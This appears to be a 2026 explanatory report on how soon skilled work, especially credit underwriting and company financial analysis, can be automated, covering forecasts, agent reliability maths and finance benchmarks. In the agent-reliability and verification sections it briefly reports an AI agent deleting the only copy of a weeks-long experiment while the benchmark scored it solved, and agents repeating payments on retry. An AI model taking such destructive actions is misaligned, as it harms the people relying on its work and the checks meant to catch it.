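# How soon skilled work can be automated, and which tasks will come last

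## What it takes to automate a skilled task

Automating a task means having a machine or program do it, so that it needs much less human labour. Skilled work takes a person months or years of training or practice to do well: valuing a company, deciding whether a building plan meets the fire code, laying bricks. Factory machines took over work that engineers could break into fixed, repeated motions, and computers later took over calculation and record-keeping. Language models, AI systems that learn to read and write from very large amounts of text, can now do much more skilled desk work than earlier software could, and robot makers hope to do the same for the manual trades. This report examines how soon machines will take over skilled work and why they take over some tasks decades after others.

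Forecasters give two broad answers. One is that machines will be able to do most skilled work within about ten years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI systems will soon match the best human AI researchers. He argues that automated research will then make many years of progress in one year, and that systems as good as the best experts in every field will follow by 2030.

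The other view is that much skilled work will stay out of reach for several decades. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 20 years for automating remote work alone, which excludes manual work. Erdil argued that real jobs are messier than the coding and reasoning tasks AI does well, that AI research needs experiments and data as well as thought, and that the industry's growth will slow as other booms have. Erdil's forecast later changed, and by the time of Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the median for full automation was 2040.

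Some researchers expect slower automation while accepting most of the premises behind faster forecasts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but society to change at the speed of people and organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the idea earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which groups AI with electricity and the internet. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "automate" means, since a system that can do a task may exist for years before an employer hands the task over.

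### Tasks, jobs and the exposure scale

A task is one definable piece of work, such as checking an invoice or laying a course of bricks. A job is a bundle of tasks. A credit analyst at a bank gathers a borrower's accounts, works out ratios, calls the borrower about figures that look odd, writes a recommendation and defends it in front of a committee. Software that works out the ratios automates only one of these tasks. The analyst may then handle more borrowers, or the bank may employ fewer analysts. If the phone call is slow and can't be skipped, it limits how many borrowers the analyst can handle, however fast the other tasks become. Economists call such a task a weak link. We therefore can't work out how many jobs will be lost just by counting the tasks that can be automated.

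Help that leaves the person doing the task is assistance. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, draws a similar line for AI as a whole, between a technology that replaces what people do and one that amplifies it, and expects AI to amplify. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, tried to locate the line task by task. They took 18,797 tasks from O*NET, a US government catalogue of what occupations involve, and had a language model rate each one under the conditions of 124 economies. The ratings measure exposure, meaning how far current technology could do or speed up a task, whether or not anyone uses it that way. There are four levels:

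- Level 0: current technology offers no credible way to save labour on the core of the task.
- Level 1: technology may help, but the core of the task takes about as much human labour as before.
- Level 2: technology could take over a meaningful part of the core, and people remain central.
- Level 3: technology could take over a large share of the core, or nearly all of it.

Garg and colleagues count a task as exposed if it is at level 2 or 3 on a scale of how much labour technology could save. A separate label records what happens to the worker. In staff scheduling, software can replace most of the labour of building a roster once someone has written down who is available and when. In food-safety monitoring, technology flags risks and inspectors still make the judgement. For roughly 45 to 55% of exposed tasks, technology could plausibly either automate the work or assist the worker, depending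 on how the employer organises the work.

The exposed share of tasks ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. These figures are a language model's estimates and deserve some caution. They correlate at 0.54 with earlier ratings by another model, GPT-4, across nearly all the tasks, and at 0.75 with people's ratings of 98 tasks. But in 11 of 12 countries, they predicted firms' technology use better than scores that are the same for every country.

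### Four conditions

To take over a task, a machine has to be able to do it, do it reliably, cost less than a person, and have permission to do it. Reliability here means the share of attempts that succeed under real working conditions without a person stepping in. A task can meet some of these conditions and not others.

At least one employer cannot automate video editing because AI is not capable enough. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) gives the example of GPT-6, an OpenAI language model that can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, but cannot do the work of Patel's video editor.

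AI agents can process airline refunds, but not reliably. (An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as search or spreadsheets.) *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated airline service desk, where they could change bookings and issue refunds. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules much less often, but each mistake would still cost an airline money.

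A task that software does well in one place may cost too much to automate in another. If invoices arrive as digital records, a program can handle supplier payments at very little cost. If they arrive on paper and the manager approves them by word of mouth, a firm would first have to pay for new record-keeping, and a clerk may be cheaper. Garg and colleagues found that 43.2% of tasks in low-income economies counted as exposed under US conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. Local equipment and skills, as well as cost, contribute to that gap.

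Computers' speed advantage over people shrinks as tasks get harder. Erdil estimated in 2025 that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at multi-step research. That pattern fits Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks people find hard are often easy for computers, and vice versa.

A legal ban can be enough to prevent the automation of legal advice. Kapoor and colleagues count bans on AI legal advice among the rules that put the status quo ahead of useful technology. A defender of the bans would answer that clients often cannot tell good advice from bad until bad advice has lost them the case.

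In practice, the conditions affect one another. Regulators are more willing to permit a system that has proved reliable, and an unreliable system costs more because someone has to check its work.

### The arithmetic of reliability

If a task has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, the chance of finishing it without an error is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
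|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A system that gets 99% of steps right will usually fail a 100-step task, while one that gets 99.9% right will usually succeed, even though the two scores look similar on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule). To complete 100 steps without an error 99 times out of 100, a system needs to get about 99.99% of its steps right.

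People are not perfect at each step either. They get through long tasks because they notice slips and put them right, so the calculation needs a term for checking. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, supplies one. A checker catches a share c of the real errors, and a repair fixes a share r of those. The checker also raises false alarms on a share f of the correct steps, and the needless repair breaks a share b of those. Success per step then becomes

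p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and each is done correctly 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 37% of the time. A checker that catches 80% of errors, repairs 90% of those it catches and raises no false alarms increases the success rate to 99.72% per step and 76% for the whole task. But if the checker also flags 5% of correct steps, and one in five of the resulting repairs introduces an error, the whole task succeeds only 28% of the time, which is worse than with no checker.

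Actual checkers can fall well short of that 80%. Dastidar measured one inside Leni, an AI business analyst that Dastidar's own company sells. It caught about 20% of the errors in spreadsheet tasks, the system repaired about 75% of those, and Dastidar saw no damage to correct work. Those rates would raise the 100-step task's chance of success only from 37% to about 43%, though the comparison is rough because Dastidar measured them over whole tasks, not single steps. Using a different model as the checker also seems to help. When the model that wrote the spreadsheet also checked it, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two, although numbers that small could be luck.

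Unsupervised agents recover poorly from their mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analyzed 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the mistake. One wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

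That last finding contradicts the assumption that steps do not affect one another. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) presents a model in which correlated errors make long tasks exponentially less reliable than independent errors do. This looks wrong if success requires a run with no errors, because at a given average error rate, clustered errors leave more runs error-free. Clustering does harm work that can tolerate one error but not twelve in a row.

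Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback it gets from its environment. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, coding agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway because feedback from the code exposed the fault. Agents operating a computer tended to notice the error but stay stuck. Retrying can be dangerous when an agent's actions have effects in the real world. In the tests that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews, half or more of simple retries repeated an action that had already taken effect, and agents restored after a fault have sent payments twice.

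Repeated sampling works extremely well when each step of a task has one definite right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) splits a task into single steps and samples answers to each step until one answer leads by k votes. If there is only one plausible wrong answer and the votes are independent, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), where p is the chance that a single sample is right. If p is 99%, a lead of two votes raises accuracy to 99.99% per step, which raises the chance of completing a 100-step task without error from 37% to 99%. The method solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and just over a million moves, without an error. But the puzzle's rules determine the right move at every step. Nobody can split a legal opinion or a company valuation into steps like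 that, and if a model has misread the contract, ten samples from it may well share the misreading.

Automating a task takes more reliability than assisting with it, because no person reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own. They ran 15 models on two benchmarks, five times per task, and found that reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. This suggests that in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, AI will assist people for a long time before it automates the work.

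### Tacit knowledge and verification

Two properties of a task largely determine whether a system can learn it and whether anyone can rely on the result.

Tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to Michael Polanyi, is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes how people acquire it by working beside someone more experienced, and how they need it even to apply written instructions. A bricklayer judges from the drag on the trowel whether the mortar is too wet. A loan officer knows which brokers to trust. An official who checks land titles knows which local office will have the missing page. The last two cases resemble ones in the *Global Automation Atlas*, which rates credit and title checks as further from automation when the work depends on relationships and local office knowledge.

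Programmers no longer have to write down every rule a task involves, because systems can now learn from examples. Before that, tacit knowledge looked like a firm barrier to automation, since a programmer cannot write down a rule that nobody can state. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Frey and Osborne assumed something like this in 2013, when they tied computerisation to programmers' ability to plan for every contingency. But systems that learn from examples need a large supply of them, and the loan officer's opinion of the brokers was probably never recorded.

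Verification means finding out whether a piece of work is correct, which can be quick and easy or slow and open to dispute. It matters during training, because a system can practise millions of times if each attempt takes almost no effort to check. It also matters in use, because somebody has to decide whether to trust the output. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Even an easy check can mislead. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run, yet the benchmark scored the agent's attempt as solved.

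Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base an economic theory on the difference between what a task costs to automate and what it costs to verify. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that users could judge in seconds. They worry about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, where a firm may profit from using the system anyway. Their central claim, that the amount of such work will keep growing, comes from a theoretical model and assumes that human checking cannot get much faster.

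Construction, customs and finance all include work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. A laser level shows in minutes whether a wall is straight, but a fault in the damp-proofing may take several winters to appear. A program can confirm at once that a customs form carries a valid tariff code, but whether the goods belong under that code can stay in dispute until a court rules. A spreadsheet engine can recalculate every formula in a credit analyst's workbook in seconds, but the bank may wait years to find out whether the borrower repays, which determines whether the analyst was right to recommend the loan.

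## Loan decisions, a financial judgement automated early

Underwriting, or deciding whether to lend someone money and on what terms, is skilled work when a person does it. A loan officer weighs the applicant's income, debts and past payments, and draws on years of experience with earlier borrowers to judge whether this one will repay. In the United States, statistical models now do much of this work for credit cards, car loans and mortgages, and they began doing so decades before language models existed.

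### From the loan officer to the score

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) compares how loan officers and scoring models can use the same credit record differently. Loan officers often used hurdles, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and could reject an application as soon as it failed one. In a scoring model, a strong payment record can make up for high debt. Loan officers also differed from one another, because each had learned from different borrowers, while a model treats the same facts the same way every time.

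Large retail stores and finance companies began scoring applicants in the late 1950s. By the end of the 1970s most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers used scoring, and mortgage lenders followed in the 1990s. Much of the delay came from missing data. In the 1960s even the largest credit bureaus, the firms that collect payment records from lenders, covered only a few cities, so a lender had to rely mainly on records of its own customers. Computers let the bureaus build national records in the late 1970s and 1980s. By the end of the 1980s companies such as Fair Isaac could sell a score calculated from those records alone.

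### How lenders build a credit score

A model builder starts with a sample of past accounts, recording what the lender knew when it opened each account and whether the borrower later defaulted (failed to repay as agreed). Defaults are scarce because most people repay. The Federal Reserve gives a traditional rule of thumb that the sample should include at least 1,500 defaults.

The builder then turns the records into characteristics, such as the share of a credit limit that the borrower is using, and divides each into ranges. A typical model keeps the eight to fifteen characteristics that predict best in combination. The usual method is logistic regression, which fits an equation of the form

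ln(good accounts ÷ bad accounts) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where each x describes the borrower and each b is a weight estimated from the sample. Since the terms simply add up, each range can carry a fixed number of points. Using less than half of the credit limit might earn 50 points, and using more than 90% of it only 10. The borrower's score is the total.

Before using the model, the builder tests it on accounts that were not used to build it. One common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap at any score between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers who fall below that score. If 70% of defaulters but only 25% of good borrowers score under 620, the gap at 620 is 45 percentage points. The statistic ranges from zero, for a model that does not separate the two groups at all, to 100, for one that separates them completely.

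Turning the score into a decision takes only arithmetic. If a lender earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $3,000 on each default, it breaks even at ten good loans for every bad one. It should lend to anyone whose score implies better odds than that, and it doesn't need to know which of those borrowers will default.

The best-known score, Fair Isaac's FICO, usually runs from 300 to 850 and ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. Payment history accounts for about 35% of its predictive accuracy, debt for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and types of credit and new borrowing for about 10% each. In Fair Isaac's figures from the 2000s, about 40% of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, compared with less than 1% among people scoring 760 or more.

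### Automated mortgage underwriting

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from US lenders, publish guidelines for the loans they will buy. In the 1990s they introduced software that applies those guidelines (Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector). The lender enters the borrower's finances and the details of the loan. According to Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, the software then returns either "Accept", which means that the loan qualifies for purchase, or "Caution", which means that a person must underwrite it by hand before the lender knows whether it qualifies. Mortgages that the Federal Housing Administration insures go through a similar scorecard, which either accepts the loan or refers it to a human underwriter.

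Foote, Loewenstein and Willen found in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* that automated underwriting systems sped up loan processing and largely replaced human assessments of credit risk. The systems also let people borrow more against the same income than the old rules had, because the ratio of a borrower's debt payments to income added little to the models' predictions of default.

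### Experiments with machine and human underwriters

Simple comparisons between lenders that automate and lenders that don't are unreliable, because the two may attract different customers. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, instead studied one large car-loan company before and after it adopted credit scoring. Profit rose by roughly $1,000 a loan, about half from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering larger or easier loans to safe ones. Scoring also narrowed the differences in profit between dealerships, according to *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, the published version of the study. Scoring based on payment records may have replaced some of the dealers' tacit knowledge of local borrowers, which some dealerships had more of than others.

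The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment at a large US lender, studied in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025). The lender buys car loans from dealers, mostly loans to people with poor credit. From 2013 it randomly assigned each application to either a new automated system or a human underwriter. The experiment covered about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships, and about 140,000 of these applications became loans.

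The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the human underwriters' loans, a gain of 2.7 percentage points over the underwriters' 26.4%. Their default rate was 1.6 points lower than the underwriters' rate of about 23.5%, even though the machine charged interest rates about 0.44 points higher. Part of the profit figure is an estimate because many of the loans were still running. But among the roughly 19,000 loans old enough not to need an estimate, the machine's profit advantage was almost the same, at 2.5 points.

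The machine and the human underwriters did about equally well on low-risk loans, and the machine did increasingly better as loans became riskier and harder to predict. This is evidence against the common view that people should handle the difficult applicants. But part of the machine's advantage had little to do with judgement. The underwriters earned commission and were bidding against other lenders for each loan. The lender restricted risky loans above 125% of the car's value, and Jansen and colleagues found that human-approved loans bunched just under that limit, with lower interest rates and riskier borrowers. After three years, the machine's loans just under the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'. A different commission scheme might have narrowed that gap without any software.

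Khoei's newer study examines how automated lending performed when the economy changed suddenly. Issuers of US securities backed by car loans must report each loan, including whether software or a person approved it. Khoei found that the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen automated far more loans above certain credit scores. At Nissan, the automated share jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below such a cutoff are much alike, so a gap in their default rates probably reflects the underwriting method. Across about 180,000 loans made from 2018 to 2022, the two methods performed about the same before the pandemic. Afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within one year, 9.1 points within two and 14.3 within three.

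The direction of that result is easier to believe than its size. Only 2.7% of the sampled loans defaulted within three years. In the full estimation, crossing a line raised the chance of automation by only about 8.5 percentage points, so the method multiplies a small difference in defaults more than tenfold. Khoei's explanation is still plausible. The models had learned from calm years, while human underwriters cut loan sizes, shortened terms and discounted credit scores that pandemic payment relief had inflated. Lenders that automated everything also did worse than lenders that kept some human underwriting, especially with borrowers who had low incomes or low scores. In the earlier experiment, the machine did best with risky borrowers. The two findings are compatible if a model handles complicated cases well when they resemble the loans it learned from, but badly when conditions change.

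### Why lenders could automate this task early

Consumer lending supplied an enormous number of nearly identical examples. By 2007 the three national credit bureaus held records on perhaps 1.5 billion accounts belonging to about 225 million people. A scoring system costs a lot to develop, but running it on a few million applicants costs little more than running it on a few hundred.

The outcome is also hard to dispute, because the borrower either repaid or didn't. The lender may wait years to learn it, but doesn't have to check decisions one at a time. It can test a model on thousands of old loans whose results it already knows, and so estimate how often the model will be wrong before using it.

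Errors are also cheap, and one error usually doesn't cause others, as it can in a long chain of steps. In a portfolio of 100,000 car loans, a bad decision costs the lender part of one loan, and the interest on the others covers it. A model that is wrong about thousands of borrowers can still do better than the people it replaces. The interest no longer covers the losses when a shock makes many loans fail together, as the pandemic threatened to do.

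### What stayed with people

Large business loans remained a matter of judgement because each one is different. In 2007 the Federal Reserve considered human judgement the only practical way to assess them. The rule of thumb about 1,500 defaults helps explain why. A bank with 500 large corporate loans, of which 1% default each year, would need 300 years to record that many defaults, and a single one might cost it more than a thousand bad car loans.

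Scores have nonetheless entered commercial lending, as a starting point for a manager's judgement. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes how a scorecard gives a company a preliminary risk rating and a manager at the lender then sets the final one, sometimes several notches away. A machine-learning model could predict the manager's final rating with more than 95% accuracy, and managers seemed to be departing from the scorecard less over time. That accuracy shows that the managers' ratings are predictable, but not that the model could predict defaults as well as managers do. The final rating also reflects opinions about the quality of a company's management, which someone has to form. AI agents now attempt some of the company analysis that goes into such ratings.

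In consumer lending, people review the applications that software can't decide. Khoei describes a car lender whose software approves clean applications, rejects clearly bad ones and passes the rest to a credit analyst. An application might reach the analyst because a ratio falls outside the automatic limits or the Social Security number doesn't match the address. The analyst can phone the dealer, question an income that looks too high for the applicant's occupation, or approve the loan if a relative will guarantee it. An old bankruptcy can lower a credit score for seven to ten years, but an analyst may see that the borrower recovered long ago.

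The share of car loan decisions made by people varies more between lenders than technology alone would explain. Ford Credit and Capital One automate nearly all of theirs, Nissan's finance arm underwrites more than half by hand, and Fifth Third Bank does all of them by hand. The automated share barely changed between 2018 and 2022. Khoei attributes this persistence to lenders' differing views of risk and their ties to dealers, and argues that some keep human underwriters partly as insurance against the next crisis. This protection is limited, since lenders could not quickly hire or train more underwriters when the pandemic came.

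### Objections and the rules in 2026

A lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Even the randomised car-loan experiment compares only the loans that the machine and the underwriters made, so it cannot show how many good borrowers either one refused. Lenders can reduce the problem by approving a small random sample of applicants below the cutoff and seeing whether they repay, though this costs money. Generic scores also partly solve it, because they are based on accounts at every lender, and someone refused by one bank may have borrowed from another. This does little for people with hardly any credit history, whom the standard FICO model often cannot score at all. Human loan officers had the same problem, usually without the records to measure it.

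Whether automated lending reduces discrimination is more contested. US law bars lenders from using race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex or marital status in a score, but a model that obeys this rule can still refuse one group more often, because the facts it does use differ between groups. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) cites work by Bartlett and colleagues as showing that algorithmic lending perpetuates gaps in loan terms, while Jansen and colleagues cite the same work as showing that it reduces discrimination. They can both be right if algorithms leave a smaller gap than loan officers did.

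The law on such unequal results changed this year. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be illegal because it falls harder on a protected group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test from its main fair-lending regulation in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Consumer groups have sued to overturn the rule but did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects written arguments to run into January 2027. The plaintiffs argue that the rule leaves two standards in force, because the Supreme Court has read the Fair Housing Act to allow disparate-impact claims, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026).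 A mortgage model may therefore face a legal challenge that a credit-card model with the same results would not.

Lenders must also give an applicant specific reasons for a refusal. A lender using a points scorecard can do this easily by comparing the applicant's points on each characteristic with the maximum and reporting the largest shortfalls. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of facts in ways that no short list describes fully. *Unpacking the Black Box* examines a related problem for regulators, who can absorb only a simplified description of a lender's model and have to choose which description to ask for. Loan officers' explanations were also imperfect, because nobody could check whether the stated reason had decided the case.

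### The number of loan officers

Frey and Osborne rated loan officers among the workers most exposed to computerisation in 2013, but the occupation has not disappeared. The United States had about 224,000 loan officers in 2002, based on figures in the government handbook entry *Loan Counselors and Officers*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 373,000 in 2006, when automated mortgage underwriting was already routine, and 289,400 in 2010, after the housing market collapsed. The bureau's *Loan Officers* gives 283,000 for 2025 and projects growth of only 1% by 2035. These counts come from different editions and may not be fully comparable, but they follow the mortgage boom and collapse much more closely than the spread of credit scoring. Nobody knows how many officers the same volume of lending would have needed without software.

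Loan officers' work changed more than their numbers did. Software may now handle the whole underwriting decision on a simple consumer loan, while the officer finds customers, explains the terms and collects documents. On other loans the officer usually reviews the software's recommendation and makes the final decision. Clerks who had less of this other work faced a worse outlook. *Credit Authorizers, Checkers, and Clerks*, another entry in the government handbook, describes 69,000 people who in 2006 spent much of the day gathering applicants' credit histories by phone and online. The bureau expected their number to fall by 8% over ten years, even as applications rose, because lenders' computers could by then get the same records directly from the credit bureaus.

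## Company analysis and financial models by AI agents

A lender can't score a large company with a statistical model, as it does a car buyer, because too few similar companies have defaulted. Someone has to read the company's accounts, work out what it earns in an ordinary year, forecast the next few years and value the business. Banks, fund managers and private equity firms (which buy whole companies and sell them later) give the early stages of this work to junior analysts. AI agents can now attempt every stage, and they do some much better than others.

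### The steps of an analyst's work

Publicly traded US companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes it in a free database called EDGAR. An analyst valuing one of these companies usually starts there.

| Step | Example | How someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the filing | Download the annual reports for two years | Look at the company name and the year |
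| Extract figures | Copy out how many shares the company bought back | Compare with the page, in seconds |
| Adjust them | Remove a one-off legal settlement from profit | Read the notes to the accounts; some adjustments remain a matter of opinion |
| Build a model | Link profit, tax, debt and value in a spreadsheet | Recalculate it; the forecasts inside it have to wait for the years to pass |
| Judge the result | Decide whether the company is worth its price | Wait years, and even then luck may explain the outcome |

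One question in *Finance Agent v1.1*, a benchmark from the language-model testing company Vals AI, needs only the first two steps and some addition. The task is to find how the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. The expert who wrote the answer added up three monthly figures from each of two annual reports and got 5,477,608 and 1,165,827, a fall of 79%, which anyone can check in a few minutes.

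Adjusting figures takes more knowledge. US health insurers must spend at least 80% or 85% of their premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan, or refund customers. One question in the next version of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* benchmark is whether the insurer Centene owed such a refund for 2020 or 2025. Centene's medical costs in 2020 were $86.3 billion. Dividing them by premium revenue of $100.1 billion gives 86.2%, just above the 85% minimum. Dividing them by premiums and service fees together, $103.8 billion, gives 83.1%, which is below it. The analyst has to know that service fees don't belong in the ratio.

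Even then, the answer depends on how one reads the question. The minimum-spending rule applies to each plan separately, and at the end of 2020 Centene owed $238 million on particular plans, although the company as a whole was above the minimum. The AI answer that passed all of Vals's checks was "no" for the company as a whole, with the plan-level refunds in a note. A client who wanted to know whether customers would get any money back would have preferred "yes".

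### The Finance Agent benchmark

Vals AI built Finance Agent with Stanford researchers, a large international bank and other finance experts. Version 1.1 has 537 questions about company filings. The easy ones require a single figure or a summary. One hard question is how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions if it used its cash and borrowed up to twice its yearly earnings. The agents can search EDGAR and the web and query the documents they find. A language model then compares the final answer with the expert's.

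The best model scored about 48% in spring 2025. By May 2026 the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 64.37%. Agents did best on simple retrieval, which is easy for a human analyst but takes a lot of time. Some of the 16-point rise may come from changes Vals made to the test at the start of 2026. Vals replaced phrases like "last three quarters" with exact dates, changed the search tool and the grading model, and gave agents clearer instructions.

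Version 2 is harder. Vals dropped the categories that tested simple retrieval, wrote 927 questions at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst, and tightened the limits on rounding errors. Each question now has several weighted checks. Some are "dealbreakers", which test for facts or figures without which the answer is useless, and an answer that fails one scores zero. If a question has four equally weighted checks, one of them a dealbreaker, an answer that passes the dealbreaker and two others scores 75% under the main method. It scores zero under the strict method, which gives credit only if every check passes.

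In June 2026 the best model scored 58% on version 2, and no model scored above 46% under strict scoring. In August the top scores were 60.60% and 50.88%, according to *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a guide from AllMind, a company in the same market. By October 29 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 65.40%, and the top strict score was 55.79%, about ten points higher than in June. The best model under strict scoring still made at least one mistake on about 44% of questions, which is the more useful figure for an employer who wants to stop reviewing the answers.

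The scores fall steadily from reading to modelling. For each type of question, the leading model on version 2 scored:

- 84.8% on analysing earnings reports
- 74.5% on analysing disclosures
- 60.5% on adjusting reported figures
- 52.0% on comparing a company's market value with those of similar companies
- 49.8% on working out the prices paid in past takeovers
- 34.5% on financial modelling

Each new version changes the scores of models that have not themselves changed.

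| Model | Change of version | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.1 to 2 | 64.4% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.1 to 2 | 60.4% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 to 2.1 | 58.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 to 2.1 | 53.5% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 to 2.1 | 65.4% | 67.7% |

AI's best finance scores fell from May to June 2026 and then recovered quickly by November, mostly because the test changed. Progress can only be measured by comparing scores on the same version of the test. The ranking of models also changed between versions. Gemini 4 Argon was almost seven points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on version 2 and slightly behind it on version 2.1.

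Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* has the newest results, dated November 19, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 2.1 with a score of 69.47%, at $4.83 and about three and a half minutes per question. Meta's Muse Ember scores 63.83% at six cents and a minute and a half per question. At these prices, most of the expense is checking the answers. If an analyst who costs $60 an hour spends half an hour verifying an answer, that adds $30, and the firm has to pay it for every answer because it doesn't know in advance which ones are wrong.

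### Correct formulas and wrong numbers

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* tests model building on its own. Agents get a business scenario and source files, and must produce a working Excel workbook of a kind that takes an expert at least five hours. They do each task in two ways. In one, they fill in a blank copy of the expert's workbook, and Vals counts the cells that match the expert's. In the other, they start from nothing, and a language model grades the workbook against a checklist covering the numbers, formulas and presentation.

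Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score, 76.67%, on October 20, 2026. When it started from scratch, it passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the number checks. The ten top-scoring models all have this gap, with 85 to 90% on formulas and 60 to 65% on numbers. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if a wrong figure in one of those cells makes its result wrong.

A small valuation shows how much damage one cell can do. A company reports an operating profit of $80 million after paying a $20 million legal settlement that it will not have to pay again. The analyst adds the settlement back, subtracts tax at 25%, and treats the result as next year's cash flow. If cash flow then grows at a rate g for ever, and investors require a yearly return of r (the discount rate), the company is worth

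value = cash flow ÷ (r − g)

Here g is 3% and r is 9%, so the analyst divides by 6%. The analyst then subtracts the company's $750 million of debt to get the value left for shareholders, who own 50 million shares.

| | Correct | Settlement missed | Discount rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported profit | $80m | $80m | $80m |
| Settlement added back | $20m | $0 | $20m |
| Adjusted profit | $100m | $80m | $100m |
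| Cash flow after tax | $75m | $60m | $75m |
| Value of the company | $1,250m | $1,000m | $1,500m |
| Value after debt | $500m | $250m | $750m |
| Value per share | $10 | $5 | $15 |

An agent that misses the settlement applies all five formulas correctly but gets all five results wrong, and it estimates the share's value at half what it should be. The debt makes the percentage error larger, because the $750 million owed to lenders stays the same and the whole error falls on the value of the equity. A reviewer could catch the mistake by reading the legal note in the filing.

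The 8% discount rate affects the share's value just as much, but no filing contains the correct rate, and two sensible analysts could choose 8% and 9%. Benchmark designers have to settle such questions in advance, in the instructions or in the expert's answer, which removes some of the judgement from the task.

Scores also vary with the type of financial model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of a company's customer or sales data, and 70% both on valuations of this kind and on leveraged buyouts, in which an investor buys a company mostly with borrowed money. Vals attributes the difference to the fact that a valuation is one long chain of linked calculations, so an early error affects everything after it, while an error in a summary doesn't spread. Vals also warns that even high-scoring work is substantial but incomplete, and not ready for a client.

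### What the benchmarks leave out

In the sample task that Vals published for the Excel benchmark, a partner at a private equity firm wants to understand a software company's customers. The instructions list the four sheets to build, define how to calculate customer retention and give the font colour for each kind of number. A real partner might ask only whether the customers were staying, and the analyst would have to decide which measure of retention answered the question and whether a few large accounts were hiding losses among the small ones.

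Hundreds of experts helped OpenAI build GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations that compares AI output with professionals' work. GPT-5.2 matched the professionals soon after the benchmark's release, yet the effect of AI on the economy remained small. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) takes this as evidence that GDPval is a poor guide to automation. It attributes the mismatch to developers' preference for tests they can run quickly and automatically, which favours tidy tasks with a clear end over the messy ones that fill most working days.

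Slow adoption by firms could also explain the small effect, even if GDPval measures ability well. In that case the effect will grow even if the models stop improving, whereas if the cause is that GDPval's tasks are unrepresentative, it will grow only once the models improve.

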